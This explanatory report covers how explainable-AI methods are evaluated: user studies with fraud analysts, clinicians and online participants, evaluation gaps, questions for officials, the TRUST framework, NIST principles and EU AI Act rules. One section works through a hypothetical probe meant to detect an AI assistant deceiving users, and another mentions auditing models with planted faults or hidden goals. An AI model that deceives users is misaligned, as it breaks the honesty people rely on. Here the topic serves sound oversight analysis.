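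The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the details alone, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. The score seems to have misled them. Explanations may have partly corrected this, but the gains of 5.5 to 8.7 points over the score alone were not statistically significant, although the follow-up study describes them as if they were. Jesus and colleagues had planned their samples to detect differences of 15 points.

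The follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), used the same retailer, analysts and explanation methods, with purchases the analysts had not seen before. It made the experiment more like the analysts' normal work.

| Feature of the design | 2021 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
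| Main measure of a good decision | Accuracy | Money lost through mistakes |
| Choices open to the analyst | Approve or reject | Approve, reject or pass to a senior analyst |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random factors; irrelevant factors |
| Purchases in each arm | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions for the analysts | About the explanations only | The same in every arm, with interviews afterwards |

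The new measure, percent dollar regret, is

regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

The researchers assumed that a genuine customer would later bring in three times the value of the current purchase, so approving a genuine $100 purchase is worth $400. Rejecting it costs $80 on average, from a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300 of later business. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, because of fees, penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud, yet it lowers accuracy by the same amount as rejecting a genuine one.

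| What the analysts saw | Regret (%) | Seconds per decision | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| Details and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 |
| The same, with SHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 |
| The same, with random factors | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 |
| The same, with irrelevant factors | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 |

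This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on the score alone, and overall it slowed the analysts down. Explanations made of irrelevant factors, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address, did about as well as real ones. Still, the analysts felt surer with real explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with an explanation, depending on the method.

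LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret in the table. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, which is higher than the accuracy in any arm, but would lose about 13% of the possible revenue if all purchases were the same size.

The follow-up is the better experiment, but although it found no evidence that the explanations help, it doesn't prove that they can't. Each arm had only about 75 fraudulent purchases. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations, but samples this small can't exclude a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The analysts also went through the arms in a fixed order and got little feedback to help them learn to use the explanations. Some of them checked the explanations against the data, which they might not do on a working day.

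The times also depend on an assumption, because the researchers added ten minutes for every purchase referred to a senior analyst. If the reported averages include those minutes, as the paper implies, about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer referrals, and only about six from quicker decisions.

The 2022 study changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change made the score help analysts instead of hindering them. The researchers suspect the artificial 50% fraud rate, because analysts who expect fraud to be uncommon will approve too many purchases when half are fraudulent. That seems likely, and changing only the rate would test it.

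### Whether faithfulness scores predict usefulness

Three analysts are too few for comparing many methods, and Colin and colleagues took the opposite approach, with 1,150 online participants and a simpler task. Participants studied images together with a model's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps from one of six attribution methods. They then had to predict the model's answers on new images without any heatmaps, since a heatmap could give the answer away. They did three rounds of this, with five new examples in each. The score for a method is

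utility = accuracy after training with heatmaps / accuracy after training without them

so 1 means no benefit. A control group saw maps of whatever stood out in the picture, made without using the model.

The results depended on the problem. One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. For this model, GradCAM had a utility of 1.34, and after the last round its users correctly predicted 84% of the model's answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps. The control maps had a utility of 0.95. On the leaves of two plant families, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad had the highest utility, at 1.13, although the plain gradient had been one of the two weakest methods on the huskies. On two species of fox that a model often confused, no method helped.

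Colin and colleagues then scored each method's faithfulness with a common automatic test, which deletes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. The scores did not predict which methods would help people. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, and some of the least useful methods scored among the most faithful.

The researchers explain the fox result by arguing that heatmaps show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that utility was lower when the regions were more alike. If the heatmaps for both foxes highlight the ears, a participant learns little from them.

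These correlations are based on only six methods per problem, and the deletion test favours methods that remove pixels in the same way internally. The study is a good reason not to choose a method by its deletion score, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but not sufficient, and Colin's results fit that view. Once several methods are faithful enough, other factors may determine which of them helps.

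### Predicting the AI, trusting it and deciding well

Colin's participants had to predict a model's answers, which few people do in their work. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results on such a task carry over to real decisions. They showed people photographs of meals and simulated an AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

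In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's verdict on meals. In another, 102 people judged the meals with the AI's advice and an explanation, with the advice alone, or without help.

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the version with similar photographs, and 58% trusted it more. People who made their own decisions preferred the version with ingredient lists, and 65% trusted it more. A designer who ran only the prediction task would have chosen the version that actual users liked less.

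When the advice was wrong, people who saw similar photographs still got 63% of the answers right, compared with 48% for those who saw ingredients, even though people trusted the ingredient explanations more.

The explanations helped overall. People were right 46% of the time unaided, 68% with the AI's advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people given both would have done at least as well by always accepting its answer.

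Which explanation is better also depends on how often the AI is right. With correct advice, people scored 78% with photographs and 81% with ingredients, a difference that may be due to chance. If it is real, then for an AI that is right a share p of the time,

accuracy with photographs = 0.78p + 0.63(1 − p)

accuracy with ingredients = 0.81p + 0.48(1 − p)

The photographs are better when p is below about 83%, and the ingredients are better above that. A study that reports only average accuracy can therefore recommend the wrong explanation for a model that is more or less reliable than the one it tested.

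Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because people avoid mental effort. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can judge a meal without it. In a smaller study that supports this, 11 people talked through their reasoning as they judged the meals, and 8 preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. Asking participants to think aloud, a standard way of testing software, seems to have made them pay more attention than ordinary users would.

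### Clinicians and biased advice

In a 2023 *JAMA* trial, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty AI model. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), two of the cases included no AI input, to measure how accurate the clinicians were without it.

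Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy was 4.4% higher than this baseline with predictions and explanations from a standard model. With predictions from a systematically biased model, it was 11.3% lower, and explanations did not reduce the harm. If a hospital received biased predictions in more than about 28% of cases and standard predictions with explanations in the rest, the loss in accuracy would outweigh the gain.

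University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These were signs that the AI was biased, and an engineer looking for faults might have noticed them at once. But the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient, and they may have overlooked the highlighted areas, misunderstood them or trusted the AI anyway. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and the accuracy figures don't show which occurred.

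### From classifiers to language models

These experiments used a random forest, image classifiers and a simulated AI, so their numbers should not be applied to today's language models. An explanation in fluent English may be easier to use than a heatmap, but also easier to believe when it is wrong.

Practitioners' opinions can't settle whether explanations help. In a small survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% said explanation methods had helped them significantly and 32.4% said moderately, but only 11.8% had run a user study. Many of those who reported a benefit may be right, but the fraud analysts also felt more confident in decisions that were no better.

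The same designs would work for newer tools, such as one that describes a chatbot's activations in words. Researchers could give auditors transcripts from models with planted faults and from harmless ones. One group would see only the transcripts, a second would also see an automatic verdict on each model, and a third would see the tool's descriptions as well. A placebo group would see the same materials as the third, but with descriptions from a different conversation. Some verdicts should be wrong, as in the *JAMA* trial, to test whether the descriptions help auditors notice the errors. People might do better or worse than AuditBench's AI agent at using a tool's clues to find the right answer.

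### Separating the method from the interface and the training

A developer whose method fails a user study can object that the display was confusing or the users were badly trained. The objection is often fair, because people's decisions can change even when the explanation method stays the same. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made better final decisions if they had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes three experiments, built around an invented medical task, on how to warn people about an AI's mistakes. The warnings reduced the influence of the AI's bias.

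A hospital that is buying a finished product should test the explanations, display and training together, because it is buying all of them. But someone who claims that one method explains models better than another has to separate the method's effect from the effects of the display and training.

The simplest step is to show every method's output in the same format, as Jesus and colleagues did. Researchers can then use placebo explanations in that format to measure how much of an effect comes from having something extra on the screen. They can also vary both the content and the display in the same study to learn whether useful information is being lost in the display. The accuracies below are invented.

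| | Plain display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant explanations | 70% | 71% |
| Real explanations | 70% | 76% |

The real explanations add nothing in the plain display but 5 points in the redesigned one, so the method does supply useful information, which the plain display failed to convey. Researchers who tested only the plain display would have rejected a good method. If they had compared only the plain display without the real explanations (70%) and the redesigned display with them (76%), they would have attributed all 6 points to the method, although 1 came from the redesign.

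It also helps to include explanations in the same format written by an expert who knows why the AI was right or wrong in each case. If even these don't improve decisions, the problem is the display, the training or the task, and the study isn't evidence against any method.

All participants should get the same instructions and a practice period with feedback, and only decisions made after the practice period should count. The follow-up fraud study recommends this because analysts in their normal jobs regularly learn which cases they got wrong. Researchers should also vary the order of the arms between participants. In the first fraud study, analysts were significantly faster with TreeInterpreter than with LIME (43.0 seconds against 50.3). In the second, they were slower with TreeInterpreter (65.6 seconds against 57.7), but not significantly. With a fixed order and three people, such differences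 may reflect practice or chance more than the method.

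## What a non-specialist needs to know before relying on a result

Officials, auditors, judges and managers usually read about an interpretability result in someone else's report, in a sentence such as "our analysis confirmed that the model does not use ethnicity". They can't repeat the experiments, but they can find out what kind of evidence supports the claim and decide how far to rely on it.

### How researchers usually support their claims

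The evidence for an explanation method is often a handful of examples. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced such methods at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. About a third supported the method only with examples, and about a fifth tested it with users. Examples are weak evidence because researchers choose which ones to print. A method that gives a sensible heatmap for one photograph in twenty will give about five for a hundred photographs, enough to fill a page.

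In 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, a review of papers on recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. It found five ways of evaluating explanations:

- case studies, which show how the system explains particular recommendations
- comparative evaluations, which set the system against others
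- parameter tuning, which tests how the results change with the system's settings
- surveys, which ask people what they think of the explanations
- operational evaluations, which test the system in actual use

*Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* (Werner, 2025) reports that 88% of the papers reviewed used case studies and 63% used comparative evaluations, but only 19% used surveys and 4% operational evaluations. Many papers combined several of these methods.

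CSET concludes that researchers strongly favour testing whether a system works as its designers specified (correctness) over testing whether it works as intended in the real world (effectiveness). It warns that its findings may not carry over to other areas of research. Nauta and colleagues, however, use "correctness" to mean faithfulness. A system can meet its designers' specification in full and still give unfaithful explanations, so an official who hears that a method "passed correctness tests" should ask which meaning the speaker has in mind.

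*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure for tests with people. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI they found, 253 mentioned something like "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. They read those and counted 128 with a human study, or 0.7% of the total. This is almost certainly too low, because their search terms left out "user study", a common name for such an experiment. The one in five that Nauta and colleagues found is probably a better guide for new methods at leading conferences.

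Of the 128 studies Suh and colleagues reviewed, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the system explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors. An official who is told that a method was tested with people therefore needs to ask who they were and what they had to do.

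### Six questions to ask

In the table's hypothetical example, an official asks a bank about its loan model. The bank has used an interpretability method to check whether applicants' postcodes affect the model's decisions.

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly do you claim? | "When we changed only the postcode, 0.4% of decisions changed." | "The model is fair to all areas." |
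| On which model, and which data? | "The version we have used since 3 May, on last year's applications from every region." | "Our lending models." |
| What is the best simpler method, and how did it do? | "Comparing rejection rates by area found two of the five faults we had planted. Our method found four." | "It beats other interpretability methods." |
| How often is it wrong, in each direction? | "In 400 cases where we knew the answer, it missed 6% of real effects and reported an effect in 3% of the cases that had none." | "It is 97% accurate." |
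| Who checked? | "A university team repeated the test on our model and was free to publish whatever it found." | "Our own experts reviewed it carefully." |
| What result would have counted against the claim? | "We decided beforehand to withdraw it if more than 1% of decisions changed." | "We would have looked into it further." |

A bad answer doesn't show that a claim is false, but it leaves the official without a reason to rely on that claim. How much that matters depends on what she plans to do. A manager choosing which of two faults to investigate first can accept weaker answers than a judge deciding whether someone suffered discrimination.

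Sometimes nobody knows a method's error rate, as when auditors search a new model for hidden goals. A developer who admits this gives a better answer than one who quotes an error rate from an easy benchmark.

It also helps to ask what the people who checked the result had access to. Someone who read only the report can spot a gap in the argument but can't tell whether the researchers left out cases where their method failed. One of the easiest ways to test whether a result depends on what the model learned is to run the method on a randomised copy of the model, which should give a different result.

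### A sentence from a safety report

Suppose a developer's safety report contains this claim: "Interpretability analysis confirms that our assistant rarely deceives users. A probe with 99% accuracy flagged only 1.1% of 100,000 conversations."

The sentence makes two claims, that the probe detects deception and that the assistant rarely deceives anyone. What "deceives" means depends on the labelled examples the developer used to train the probe. If these came from conversations in which the developer told the assistant to lie, the probe may detect lies told on request but miss the unprompted lies that users would worry about. "Interpretability analysis confirms" also suggests that somebody worked out how the assistant comes to lie, which a probe alone cannot show.

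"Our assistant" could refer to any version. If the developer retrained the assistant after building the probe, the 99% may describe a model no longer in use. The 100,000 conversations could have come from customers or from employees running routine tests.

The developer doesn't name a simpler method for comparison. An obvious one is a language model that reads the transcripts, and the comparison would be fair only if both methods had the same labelled examples. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked the result. The word "only" implies that 1.1% is low, but the developer doesn't report setting a limit in advance, so it could have described 4% the same way.

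That leaves the question of how often the probe is wrong, and "99% accuracy" does not answer it.

### What an alarm means when deception is rare

Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 conversations are deceptive. The probe catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

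Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. The probe wrongly flags just 1% of honest conversations, but there are so many of them that these false alarms far outnumber the deceptive conversations.

The developer's figure is still correct, because the probe classifies 95 + 98,901 = 98,996 conversations correctly, or 99%. But a program that never raises an alarm would classify 99,900 correctly, or 99.9%, and would catch nothing. When the thing to be detected is rare, overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a detector.

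The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of conversations that are deceptive, s is the share of deceptive conversations that the probe catches, and f is the share of honest ones that it wrongly flags. If half of the conversations in a benchmark are deceptive, 99% of this probe's alarms are real. At one in ten the figure is 91%, and at one in a hundred it is 49%. A developer can therefore report excellent results from a benchmark and get mostly false alarms in use, although the probe hasn't changed. For half the alarms to be real at one deceptive conversation in a thousand, the probe would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of honest conversations, about a tenth of its current rate.

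The probe is still useful. If reviewers read all 1,094 flagged conversations, they will find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, whereas 1,094 conversations picked at random would contain about one. At five minutes per conversation, the review takes about 91 hours, or just under an hour for each deceptive conversation found.

The probe is a poor basis for automatic action. If the company cut off every flagged conversation, about 11 in 12 of the interruptions would be mistakes. The company could first run a second check on the flagged conversations. If that check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, about 90 real cases and 10 false ones will remain. If both checks are wrong about the same conversations, such as those where a user is writing a story about a liar, the second check will help much less.

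With these numbers, a flagged conversation is 9% likely to be deceptive. An expert witness might mistakenly tell a judge that it is 99% likely, because the probe wrongly flags only 1% of honest conversations. The 99% figure would be right only if other evidence had made deception in that particular conversation about 50% likely before the probe flagged it.

A conversation that the probe doesn't flag is much less likely to be deceptive than one picked at random. Only 5 of the 98,906 unflagged conversations are deceptive, or about 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all conversations.

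An official can learn very little from the number of alarms about whether the assistant deceives people. If the probe wrongly flags 1.1% of honest conversations instead of 1%, a completely honest assistant would produce about 1,100 alarms in 100,000 conversations, slightly more than the developer saw. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged conversations to find out whether they are deceptive. The developer's statement would be more useful if it read: "On 100,000 customer conversations with the release version, the probe raised 1,094 alarms. Outside reviewers read 300 of these and judged 26 to be deceptive by the definition in our appendix. We have not measured how many cases the probe misses in ordinary use."

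### The TRUST framework

An official comparing several methods may want a standard form. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose one called TRUST, with five tiers that demand increasingly strong outside evidence. They also provide a TRUST Card, on which an evaluator can grade each tier as robust, partial or unaddressed.

The table gives their grades for two methods. Iterative random forest (iRF) trains many decision trees and searches for combinations of factors, such as pairs of genes, that recur when it resamples the data. Generative causal testing (GCT) produces plain-English hypotheses about what a region of the human brain responds to.

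| Tier | What an evaluator should be able to show | iRF | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | The model predicts well, the explanation matches how it works, and the information is useful to a particular person for a particular task | Robust | Partial |
| 2. Rigorous epistemic grounding | Independent experts reviewed the explanations, preferably without knowing which were real, and could keep up with the volume | Partial | Partial |
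| 3. Unifying semantic understanding | Similar inputs get similar explanations, and people from different professions understand the words in the same way | Robust | Partial |
| 4. Scope transferability | The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Targeted prospective validation | Someone acted on the explanation in the real world and got the result it predicted | Robust | Robust |

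The heart disease study behind some of iRF's grades shows what good evidence can look like. The researchers mixed the genes and gene pairs that iRF had picked out with random pairs and pairs it had ranked in the middle, and heart biologists reviewed them without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments then confirmed four of iRF's five suggestions.

Tier 3 deals with people using the same word to mean different things, a problem officials will recognise. A statistician may use "bias" for an estimate that is consistently too high or too low, while a regulator takes it to mean discrimination, and both may sign the same report.

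A method can do well on a late tier without having passed the earlier ones. GCT has a language model write a story that should activate a chosen part of the brain, and researchers then scan people who hear the story. This is a direct real-world test, so GCT earned the top grade on Tier 5. But a language model also writes the summary that serves as the explanation, and it may oversimplify or invent things, which is one reason GCT gets only "partial" on Tier 1. An official should therefore ask for all five grades, because a method with one high grade may still have a weakness that matters to her.

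The grades call for some caution. Yu helped develop all four methods that the paper assesses, and the framework grew out of work on iRF, which scored best. Four successes in five is also a small sample, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The evidence that 80% of iRF's top 20 pairs for fruit flies were real came from experiments already in the literature, not from new tests of its predictions.

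TRUST also has few numerical thresholds, so two evaluators could grade the same method differently. No tier requires a comparison with a simpler method, so a deception probe could in principle do well on all five tiers and still be no better at detecting deception than a language model that reads the transcripts. TRUST is most useful for finding which kinds of evidence are missing, with a comparison to a simpler baseline added to the list.

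### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead describes what an explainable system should do. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) proposes its principles only for systems that are meant or required to be explainable. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan and gives low income as the reason.

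1. Explanation. The system gives some evidence or reason for its output. The bank's system meets this principle whether or not the reason is true, because the principle sets no standard of quality.
2. Meaningful. The people who receive the explanation understand it. Most applicants would understand "low income".
3. Explanation accuracy. The explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output. The bank's system meets this only if income really led to the rejection.
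4. Knowledge limits. The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. A bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple should report that it can't find a bird.

A false explanation can satisfy NIST's first two principles if it is easy to understand. A vendor who says that a product "provides clear explanations in line with NIST's principles" may have tested only those two, so a buyer should ask how the vendor measured the third, accuracy. When NIST published the principles, researchers were still developing ways to measure it, and NIST set no passing score.

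Phillips and colleagues also separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer was right. The bank may have been right to reject the applicant, who was already deep in debt, while giving her a false reason. She might then spend a year raising her income and be rejected again. Judges have used algorithms to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and Phillips and colleagues warn that an inaccurate explanation in court could lead to a miscarriage of justice.

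The second and third principles can conflict, because a complete account may be too much for an applicant to follow. Phillips and colleagues accept that the right level of detail depends on the audience. An official can ask for both a short explanation for the people affected and a detailed one that a specialist can check against the model.

### What EU law requires

According to *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024), EU and US policy makes explainability a central requirement, even though it is technically hard to achieve.

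Two articles of the EU's AI Act matter most here. Article 13 requires the provider (the company that develops a high-risk system) to make the system transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and, where applicable, how it can help explain its output.

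Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person can ask for an explanation if a deployer used the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and if they think the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that this covers decisions in which a person had the final say, whereas the older rule on automated decisions in EU data protection law covers only decisions made without a person.

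Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 expressly requires anyone to validate an explanation. Article 13 requires information about the system's accuracy, which NIST calls decision accuracy. A court might decide that a false explanation can't be "meaningful", but Article 86 does not oblige the deployer to test whether its explanations are faithful or help people. Neither article would normally apply to the sentence about the deceptive assistant, because it concerns a chatbot's general behaviour rather than a decision about a particular person.

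The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, kept the wording of both articles but changed the dates.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 13, for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
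| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

The European Union gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. It is not among the postponed provisions, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte says in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. The amended transitional rule also supports the later date, because it exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. The later date therefore seems the better reading, though a court could disagree, and anyone with a live case should take legal advice.

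This exemption could last for years. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer who buys an older hiring system in 2028 may therefore have no right under Article 13 to information about how to interpret its output. If she wants that information, or evidence that the system's explanations are accurate, she will have to ask for it in the contract.
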